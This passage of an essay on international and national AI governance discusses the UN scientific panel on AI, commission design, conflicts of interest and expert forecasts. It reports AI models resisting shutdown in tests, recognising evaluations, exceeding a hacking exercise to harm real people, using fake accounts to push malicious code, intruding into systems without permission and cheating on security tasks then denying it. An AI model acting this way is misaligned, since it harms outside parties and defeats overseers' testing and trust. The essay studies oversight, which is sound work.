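Ho and colleagues expected a commission to face political difficulties and a shortage of research to assess. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, but nothing comparable existed on the risks of advanced AI. They suggested that the commission hold conferences and publish research agendas to encourage more research. If governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, there would be no mature scientific discipline to protect them from political pressure. Including more countries would add legitimacy but make agreement harder. Ho and colleagues concluded that a commission was worth having in most circumstances, but that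 a broadly representative one might fail to build a consensus, and that smaller, less formal panels might be needed because AI develops so quickly.

The UN chose a broadly representative panel. In 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body, which recommended creating a panel. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. Guterres nominated 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates (Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). They serve for three years in a personal capacity. Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, became co-chairs.

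The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments in the Assembly. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian nominee. The remaining 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The American representative called the panel and the related Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence."

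At the same meeting, Britain urged the panel's members to publish rules for how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements. The panel needed such rules because the resolution had left these matters open. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments settled for a vague text because they could not agree on a detailed one. The IPCC's rules, by contrast, come from a plenary of all its member governments.

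Independence was the most contentious issue. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran itself, while richer countries opposed letting governments influence it in any way. Nearly everyone wanted the panel to be independent of technology companies, but Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. Without them, the panel would have lost some of the few people who have seen how those firms build their models.

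### What the UN panel found

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. No government approved the text, which represents a "broad consensus" among the members, none of whom has to endorse every point. The first full report is due in 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and no scientific guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Testing is also becoming less reliable, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and can give misleading results. Developers design most of the safety tests themselves, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

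The panel was less certain about biological weapons. It found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a dangerous organism, but it could not say how large the resulting risk is or under what conditions it might lead to a deliberate pandemic. This handles uncertainty better than the IPCC's sea-level range, because the panel names the worst case and admits that it cannot estimate the risk.

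The International AI Safety Report says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act.

The panel's mandate covers only non-military AI. This limit is awkward because the same model might help an army, a criminal group or a hospital. The panel leaves out chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military, although a pathogen would be just as dangerous whoever made it.

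The UN panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy, but it calls a UN-based forum "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. It also suggests that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. Both remarks are mild and may be right, but a government that already suspects the UN of overreach will notice that a UN panel has spoken well of the UN's own projects.

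### Another report, with the same chair

A second international assessment, the International AI Safety Report, has existed for longer. Britain commissioned it after hosting the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and chose Bengio as chair. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
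|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Member governments, through two UN agencies | The British government, with support from about 30 countries | The UN General Assembly |
| Scope | Climate science, impacts and responses | What general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Authors | Hundreds of scientists for each report | About 100 experts, including a core writing team | 40 appointed members |
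| What governments do | Comment on drafts and approve the summary | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members |
| Timing | About six and a half years | Yearly, with short updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs |

The Safety Report has a narrower scope than the UN panel, which leaves more room for the risks of advanced AI. The panel must also cover farming, child safety, jobs and the thousands of languages that AI systems handle badly. But it has a better claim to represent everyone, since each UN member could vote on its membership.

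The two reports do not independently confirm each other, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma. The agreement of the UN panel's other members still adds some support. They include people from China, Russia, Iran, Israel and the United States, who were free to object but accepted a text stating that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing its risks may lead to catastrophe.

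### Should governments approve the findings?

Neither AI report needs governments' approval. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended a compromise between this arrangement and the IPCC's, drawing on experience with nuclear proliferation and civil aviation as well as climate. It was published in May 2025, while governments were still negotiating the UN panel's design.

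The proposed panel would have a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts with no direct ties to industry or government, intended to ensure scientific rigour. Four working groups, each with up to three people with industry ties, would support the committee, and separate councils would advise on behalf of industry and civil society. A council of 40 member states, intended to provide legitimacy, would approve the list of experts and the annual report. The council could add footnotes recording dissent, and could change the report's wording if two-thirds of its members agreed.

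A two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 governments, could approve the report, so no single government could hold it up, whereas one can at the IPCC. But the same majority could also rewrite a scientific finding it disliked. The IPCC's authors can veto inaccurate wording, but the outline by Morse and colleagues gives experts no such veto. This is a serious weakness, because a vote among states can't make a claim about AI more accurate.

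The footnotes are a better idea. A government that rejects a finding would have to put its name to the objection, and readers would still see what the experts wrote. A panel could adopt footnotes without giving governments any power to amend the text.

An approval stage would probably not have won US support. The US representative objected to the UN dealing with the subject at all, and a council of 40 states would have increased the UN's involvement.

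### The Geneva meetings

The UN panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, at the opening of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Citizens' Track hopes to attach public assemblies to this annual forum. The United States largely stayed out of the Dialogue, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended over two days, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

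The Dialogue produced a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than an agreement. The co-chairs saw views converging in four areas. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them as AI's promise for development weighed against its risks, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of the four is specifically about loss of control or catastrophic misuse, although the panel had just presented findings on both.

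Many delegations had more immediate concerns. A government without enough computing power or trained staff may reasonably care more about getting access to AI than about losing control of a model somebody else is building. In February, China had urged the panel to treat capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and govern AI themselves, as a core issue. The panel published a brief on the subject in November (UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*). The members may have chosen the topic on its merits, but a panel can respond to governments' priorities even when governments have no vote on its text.

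Five civil society coalitions, in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), called the Dialogue an important start but complained that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that there were few chances to engage directly with governments. They asked for practical changes, such as help with visas and two weeks' notice of any change to a session's format. They also wanted bans or moratoria on certain uses of AI, including those that make it much easier to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

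Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, were more critical. They credit the organisers with widening the conversation, since more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they argue that researchers and campaigners have already documented many of AI's harms, and that there is still no way to make companies and governments act. They want the Dialogue to develop mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits, and to hold regular regional meetings with their own resources.

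Their criticism is persuasive for harms such as sexual deepfakes, where more evidence would change little. It is weaker for loss of control. Specialists still disagree about how likely that is and which safeguards would work, so a shared assessment would be useful.

In the same week, on 8 July, the AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting in Geneva. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, convenes and staffs it. Its co-chairs are President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. It has more than 40 founding members, who are heads of state and government, company executives and heads of UN agencies (Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026)).

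The AI for Good Commission is a poor match for a public commission that takes evidence and reports, despite its name. ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* gives its purpose as finding "practical pathways" to strengthen trust, support responsible innovation and enhance human abilities. The overview lists many topics, including unintended consequences and the concentration of computing power, but it sets no specific question or deadline and names no recipient for a report. The commission follows the model of an earlier ITU commission that has promoted broadband access for more than 15 years. At the first meeting, members called for urgent action on trust, fair access and practical uses of AI, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026).

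This commission may be good at raising money and attention for countries that lack access to AI, but it is badly placed to investigate whether AI agents are safe, because one of its co-chairs runs a company that sells them. ITU presents the commission as a complement to the UN's scientific panel, so a government that wants a risk assessment should go to the panel.

### Can an annual report keep up?

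The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten its hardest network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. But the network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and an earlier OpenAI model had never beaten it. The median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

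The UN panel's preliminary report came out between those two results. The panel's next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 (United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). A government that relied only on the annual reports might not learn of the December result for about five months.

If a panel takes *L* months to turn evidence into a report and publishes every *T* months, its newest published evidence is *L* + *T* months old just before the next report appears. The benchmark results in the preliminary report run to about May 2026, so *L* was about two months. If *T* is twelve, the newest published evidence gets to be about 14 months old.

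The panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. After 14 months at that rate, the systems in use could handle tasks four to eleven times as long as those in the latest report. A climate-style cycle of six and a half years would be far too slow, because the same trend, if it lasted, would multiply task length more than 2,000 times even at the slower rate.

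Some of the panel's figures are already out of date. It put the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic subjects, at 45%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools.

Other findings stay accurate for much longer. Next year, developers will probably still design most of their own safety tests, and a few companies in two countries will probably still build nearly all the leading models. An annual report is adequate for describing institutions but too slow for describing what the models can do.

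### Faster ways to report

The UN panel's main remedy is the thematic brief, a short report on one subject that the panel can publish at any time. The first covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates to between May and July. The panel published the brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly.

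In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that three conditions researchers had long worried about had occurred together outside a laboratory: an AI system had a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allowed it to. The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable.

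The brief came quickly, about two months after the incident ended. At the rates in the study the panel cites, the length of tasks AI can handle would grow by only 20 to 40% in that time.

But briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as Oweke points out. The panel released this one as an "advance unedited version", and its announcement warned that the traditional model of safeguarding AI was "unravelling". IPCC delegates could have debated that word at length. The panel may well be right, but if it makes a serious mistake in a brief about a famous incident, governments will trust its annual reports less too.

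Morse and colleagues offer a way to reduce this risk. Their working groups would report every six months, and whenever necessary on urgent topics. They would publish each report as a preliminary draft, then consult the main expert committee before publishing a final version. The UN panel could do the same with its briefs. It could also invite comments on each draft and publish a reply to every comment, as the IPCC does. Written replies take much less work than line-by-line approval, and they let outsiders see whether the authors had an answer to the objections.

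The International AI Safety Report published two short updates in October and November 2025, between its first and second full reports, because the field was moving too fast for a yearly publication.

A panel that only reviews existing research cannot be faster than the people who do the research. The December result came from a national institute that tests models itself and published its findings directly. Governments with enough specialists can read such results the same day. Most governments cannot make much use of them. The UN panel found that even most rich countries' governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. For those governments, a two-page explanation within a month would be more useful than a thorough chapter the following summer.

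The panel could prepare for this by deciding in advance which results would matter. In July 2026, for example, it could have listed "a model breaks into a hardened company network without human help" as a threshold, explained what that would mean for hospitals and power companies, and promised a brief within 30 days of the first credible report. Governments would then have had five months to plan before the threshold was crossed. Choosing the thresholds would be difficult because the members would have to agree on how much danger an ability implies before an incident had made the answer obvious.

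## The expertise such bodies need, and how to get it

A commission that obtains a developer's test records still needs people who can interpret them. Nobody knows the whole subject, so founders have to decide which kinds of expertise the members themselves need and which the commission can get from hired experts or witnesses.

| Knowledge | The question it answers | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and alignment research (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) | How do these systems work, and could people lose control of them? | At least two members, who disagree |
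| Testing of models | What can a model do, and how far can anyone trust the result? | A member, and staff who can run tests |
| Computer security | Could someone steal a model, or use one to break into other systems? | A member, with specialists on call |
| Biosecurity | How much does AI help someone make a dangerous organism? | A member, and witnesses heard in private |
| Economics | Who gains and who loses, and what would delay cost? | A member, and staff for the calculations |
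| Law and verification | What can a government require, and how would it know that others had complied? | Two members, since few people know both |
| Risk analysis | How likely and how bad is each harm, and which estimates deserve belief? | A member |
| Ethics | What risks may some people impose on others? | A member, and witnesses from several traditions |
| History of technology | What happened when people tried to control earlier technologies? | Mostly staff and witnesses |
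| Experience of affected people | What would a harm, or a safeguard, mean in practice? | Members and witnesses |

Staff can establish facts such as how many chips a data centre holds. People disagree about whether loss of control over AI is plausible, and a commission should include members from different sides of that dispute, because members decide the wording of the report. The other members need to know enough to ask why a developer chose one test over another. The Cambridge residents who reviewed genetic research reached a similar level of understanding of their subject in a few months.

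A commission needs members from outside computer science, because specialists tend to reduce a subject to the risks they know, as critics said of Asilomar. The people most exposed to a risk also differ from the people who manage it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but put most of the responsibility on developers and governments.

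Commissions need risk analysts, who are easy to overlook because developers publish so many test scores. Those scores measure what a model can do, but the danger also depends on who might use it and how well their targets can defend themselves. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends numerical estimates where there are good records, as in cybersecurity, and carefully built scenarios where there are not, as with loss of control.

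A commission can borrow much of its technical staff, for example from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading systems before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. But the institute works closely with the developers of those systems, so a commission that borrows its staff should also hire a few people who have no such relationship to protect.

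### Conflicts of interest

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the developers, own shares in them, or depend on them for grants and computing power. For example, CNBC reported in October 2022 that Eric Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while chairing the National Security Commission on AI, without disclosing it publicly. He and entities connected to him made more than 50 investments in AI companies during his term. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any rule, which suggests that the rules were too weak for a body that was advising Congress to spend more on AI.

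Public disclosure would have let readers judge Schmidt's advice for themselves, but people are poor at judging how much to discount advice from someone with a conflict of interest. In 2005 the psychologists Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which volunteers guessed the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

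Recusal means a member withdraws from any decision that affects their own interests. It suits a regulator ruling on one company's licence, but on a commission that reports on the whole industry, a member with shares in a developer would have to withdraw from most of the work.

Quotas limit the number of members with conflicts of interest. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine recommended that such members be a minority of any group writing guidelines for doctors, and that none of them chair it. The international panel that Morse and colleagues proposed would have a similar limit on industry ties. A quota lets a commission include some people with inside knowledge, but if the other members have never seen a leading model in development, they may defer to the few who have.

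The World Health Organization's cancer research agency has a better way to use experts with conflicts of interest. When it assesses whether a substance causes cancer, they can attend as "invited specialists", who answer questions but do not draft the evaluation or vote on it. An AI commission could treat developers' employees the same way.

The drawback is that few members will have trained a leading model. Founders can gain some of that experience by appointing someone who has left a developer and sold all their shares in it. They should also bar members from working for a developer for a year or two after their term ends, since the hope of a job can influence someone as much as a salary.

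Reputations create conflicts of interest too. A researcher who has warned of catastrophe for ten years, or has mocked such warnings, would find it hard to conclude that they had been wrong. Excluding both kinds of researcher would leave hardly anyone who knows the subject, so it is better to appoint some of each.

### Getting at what the companies know

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that the first International AI Safety Report had no way to use secret or company-owned data. A national commission with the power to compel evidence could obtain some of that data.

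On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say that the weaknesses are mathematical flaws that have always existed, that they are not an immediate threat to the public, and that they do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies had reported the flaws promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

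A commission with only public documents could have noticed that the official warnings about the encryption flaws found by AI models were hard to reconcile. On 2 December three federal bodies announced that there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, one of the three, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements could be true if, for example, the flaws mattered more for state secrets than for online shopping, but nobody outside the small group who knew the details could tell whether that was the case.

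A commission with the power to demand documents could have checked whether the companies reported the flaws promptly, who had access to the findings, and whether officials asked for changes to the statement. Any competent investigator can establish these things from emails and access logs, and publishing most of the answers would not help an attacker.

The commission would have needed specialists to assess the mathematics. But the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post about earlier discoveries, that a complete attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The commission might not even need the code. Its staff could create a new key, give the company only the public half, and ask it to forge a signature. If the signature passed verification, they would know that the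 attack worked without learning how.

That test doesn't work for an attack that only makes a code somewhat easier to break, because breaking it may still take far more work than any computer can do. In that case, the company would have to show the commission a proof. Software can check that a proof is valid, but Green warns that human experts often still have to check that it proves the right theorem. The commission would need two or three cryptographers with security clearances. Such checks are feasible. The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US government, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

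The hardest claim to check is that there is no immediate threat, because it depends on whether anyone hostile has found the same flaws. The companies themselves point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. A commission could ask the intelligence agencies what they know, but it would have to report the answer as a judgement.

The companies may have been right to withhold their methods. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had named the algorithms in which the model found weaknesses and described the attacks, but those attacks did not affect any system in use. The December flaws were more sensitive. The problem is that two companies and the officials they consulted decided what everyone else would learn. A small commission team with security clearance could have read the evidence within days and published a page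 listing which claims it had and had not confirmed.

Commissioners should also ask for complete records instead of a company's summary of them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems without permission. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth, which staff found in August in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They came across the set while collecting transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company then scanned some 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. There is no reason to think that it was hiding the fourth incident, but it found the missing records because it had agreed to show them to an outside organisation.

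### Reading the test results

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reports this figure.

A model can consider that it is in a test and then behave exactly as it would have anyway, but a commissioner without help could easily read the 96% figure as proof that the model faked good behaviour that often. Anthropic's own figure for the same model, 43%, is narrower. It is the share of test transcripts in which the model's internal workings linked the belief that it was in a test to a particular choice. The blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company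 gives little or no estimate of how that belief changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, a commission can't tell from either percentage how far to discount a good result.

The discount could be very large. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in half of the tests it mistakes for real situations, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises none of them, it has about one chance in 1,000 of passing ten in a row, so ten clean results are strong evidence of safety. If it recognises 96% of them, it fails only 2% of the time and has about an 82% chance of passing all ten, so the same results are almost no evidence of safety. This is the worst case, since it assumes that the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, but a commission should ask the developer for evidence that this assumption is wrong.

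Bad test results are more informative than good ones. In July 2026 AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

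Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulations and found that the model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

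Newer models behaved better in tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models were better at recognising tests. A commission needs a member who would propose an experiment to resolve this, such as making the tests more realistic and checking whether the good behaviour continues, because it can't find the answer by asking which organisation is more trustworthy.

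Ability scores need the same care. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI checked cheated on security tasks, and most did not admit it when asked. Somebody has to read what the model did before the commission repeats the model's score.

### When the experts disagree

Researchers have surveyed experts on advanced AI for more than a decade. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. The 170 respondents gave a median date of 2040 to 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI, and put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. Katja Grace led larger surveys on when researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2061 among 352 researchers in 2016, and 2047 among 2,778 in 2023. It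 is unclear how much of that shift reflects new evidence, because forecasters have long tended to place such AI 15 to 25 years away, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

The answers also depend on the wording. In 2023 Grace's team asked some researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others for the probability that this would happen through loss of control of AI, and the median was 10%. The two medians can't both be right, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome and can't be more likely than all of them combined.

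In a 2022 tournament, specialists in catastrophic risks gave a median of 6% for human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median was 1% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting shorter-term events (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). The gap was proportionally widest for extinction from an engineered pathogen, where *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives medians of 1% for the biology specialists and 0.01% for the superforecasters. Averaging those two figures gives about 0.5%, which is half the specialists' median and 50 times the superforecasters'.

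The best current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. It regularly questions more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and some 1,400 members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, roughly 800 million people, within five years. These are the experts' medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

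| If AI progress up to 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists thought that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow so large, since some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective rules first. The panel's next survey considered benefits, and its forecasts for rapid progress included a ten-year rise in life expectancy (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). A commission that quoted only one of the two surveys would mislead its readers.

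Noetel's experts look far more alarmed. In *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But a catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and this definition explains much of the difference. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. If Noetel's 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 85%. The two groups may really disagree, or Noetel's experts may have counted the same disaster under several types of risk. A commission's staff would have to find out which before citing either group's estimates.

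Even good expert panels can underestimate how quickly AI is advancing. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on one panel expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, with the middle half of the distribution running from 2039 to 2065 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The panel defined it as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The same experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. A panel that underestimates what AI can do does not necessarily underestimate its danger, but a commission should give the date of every forecast it quotes.

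The institute has also studied how much discussion narrows disagreement about AI risk. In 2024 it reported on 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics who had debated for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group still put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics at about 0.1%. The two groups' views of the next thousand years were much closer, so a good deal of their dispute was over timing. Explaining this to a legislature would be more useful than giving it a figure between 0.1% and 20%.

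A commission can report its own split in the same spirit. Suppose that eight of its 15 members put the chance of a disastrous loss of control within 20 years at about 0.5%, six put it at about 20%, and one declines to give a number. The average is roughly 9%, which nobody on the commission believes. The report could instead read:

> Eight members think this very unlikely, with estimates from 0.1% to 1%, because they expect smaller accidents to lead to effective rules first. Six put it between 10% and 30%, because they expect competition to continue after such accidents. Both groups would change their estimates after a serious accident, depending on whether governments restricted the systems responsible within a year. One member thinks the evidence does not support a number.

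This gives legislators the range of estimates, each side's reasons, a named point of disagreement and an event that would test it. Officials who have to weigh costs against benefits may still need a single figure, and averaging the estimates is a defensible way to get one. The average belongs in an appendix, beside the individual estimates.

Members who can't accept a finding should publish a minority statement in the same volume. Pouget and colleagues describe one from the interim International AI Safety Report, in which the Irish representative recorded a concern that the general tone was "excessively negative". This objection is too vague to be useful. A dissenter should identify the finding, write the sentence they would put in its place, and give the evidence for it.

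### A roster for 15 seats

The draft mandate for a national commission called for 12 members, six appointed by each party's leaders. With 15 members, each side could appoint seven and both could agree on the last. The commission should then need eight votes to compel evidence, so that neither party's appointees can do it alone.

| Seat | Reason for it | What is lost by it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Machine-learning researcher who thinks catastrophe unlikely | Can challenge alarming claims on technical grounds | May dismiss abilities that no present system has |
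| 2. Alignment researcher who thinks loss of control a serious danger | Knows how training goes wrong | Has a career that depends on the danger being real |
| 3. Former developer engineer with no shares | Knows which records exist, and so what to demand | Has knowledge that dates within a year, and perhaps a grudge |
| 4. Specialist in testing models | Can tell what a result supports | May need the developers' goodwill for future work |
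| 5. Computer security specialist with a clearance | Can judge secret findings such as the flaws in cryptography | Can't share some of the reasons with other members |
| 6. Microbiologist with public health experience | Can tell a usable recipe for a pathogen from a frightening one | Has little to add on most other subjects |
| 7. Economist | Counts the cost of delay as well as of harm | May neglect what has no price |
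| 8. Regulatory lawyer | Can draft a bill that survives in court | Draws discussion towards what present law allows |
| 9. Former arms inspector | Knows how governments hide things | Is used to missiles, which are harder to copy than software |
| 10. Risk analyst from aviation or nuclear power | Turns vague fears into scenarios that others can check | Is used to long accident records, which AI lacks |
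| 11. Moral philosopher | Makes members say who bears each risk | May pass for the public's voice on questions of value |
| 12. Historian of technology | Remembers confident predictions that failed | Can find a precedent for almost anything |
| 13. Nurse who works with AI tools | Sees how staff get round safeguards | Knows one kind of workplace |
| 14. Emergency manager from a water company | Would have to cope with an attack | May care more about recovery than prevention |
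| 15. Former head of a public inquiry, chosen jointly | Has handled witnesses, secrets and deadlines | May prefer a unanimous report to a clear one |

If the commission can have only 12 seats, the historian could join the staff, the microbiologist could appear as a witness, and the arms inspector could advise on the chapter about international agreements. Dropping either of the first two researchers to save a seat would be a mistake, because the other would then settle most technical arguments unopposed.

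## Who speaks for humanity: choosing the public's representatives

The 15 experts on that roster do not represent the public, but elected politicians would appoint them, and voters who disliked the result could vote against those politicians. The world as a whole has no common electorate, no parliament, and no register from which to draw names. Anyone who sets up a body to speak for humanity therefore has to explain why its particular members may do so.

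### What makes someone a representative

In 1967 the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four views of representation, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the question that goes with each. A global assembly of 100 people chosen by lot would do well on some and badly on others:

- Formal: who authorised the representatives, and can the people they represent punish or remove them? The assembly does badly, because nobody asked the world's permission and the members never face an election.
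- Descriptive: do they resemble the people they represent? A fair lottery does well.
- Symbolic: do those people accept them? Most of humanity will never have heard of the assembly.
- Substantive: do they advance those people's interests? Nobody can judge this until the members have made recommendations.

People can easily answer one kind of question with evidence that bears on another. For example, if a critic asks who gave the assembly its authority, pointing out that half its members are women doesn't answer the question.

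Organisers can make members chosen by lot more accountable without holding elections. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes accountability through punishment from accountability through giving reasons, and these members can publish their reasons and take questions. They will also be accountable to whoever pays for the assembly, because funders can withdraw their money, which is a reason to have several funders.

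Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, criticizes Pitkin for treating the people represented as already known, so that only the representative needs study. He sees representation as a claim that somebody makes and others can reject. The maker offers an audience a subject that stands for an object, which is the maker's picture of the people represented. Saward distinguishes this picture from the referent, the actual people, who are always more varied.

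Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which reports the company's interviews with Claude users, fits this scheme. Anthropic is the maker and the interviewees are the subject. The title gives the number of interviewees, but the heading above the findings is "What people want from AI", which widens the object to people in general.

Members of an audience can "read back" a claim to represent them, as Saward puts it, by asking "who are you to tell me what I want?" Such a claim can also silence people, because others see no need to hear from them once someone appears to have spoken for them.

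Saward's article mostly doesn't address which claims to represent people deserve acceptance. In his later work, summarised in *Making Representations*, he argues that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy when the appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. A global assembly could try this on a small scale. After it reported, independent pollsters could present its main recommendations and reasons to random samples of people in a range of countries, ask whether the members had spoken for them, and publish the answers.

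### Everyone affected, and Dahl's doubt

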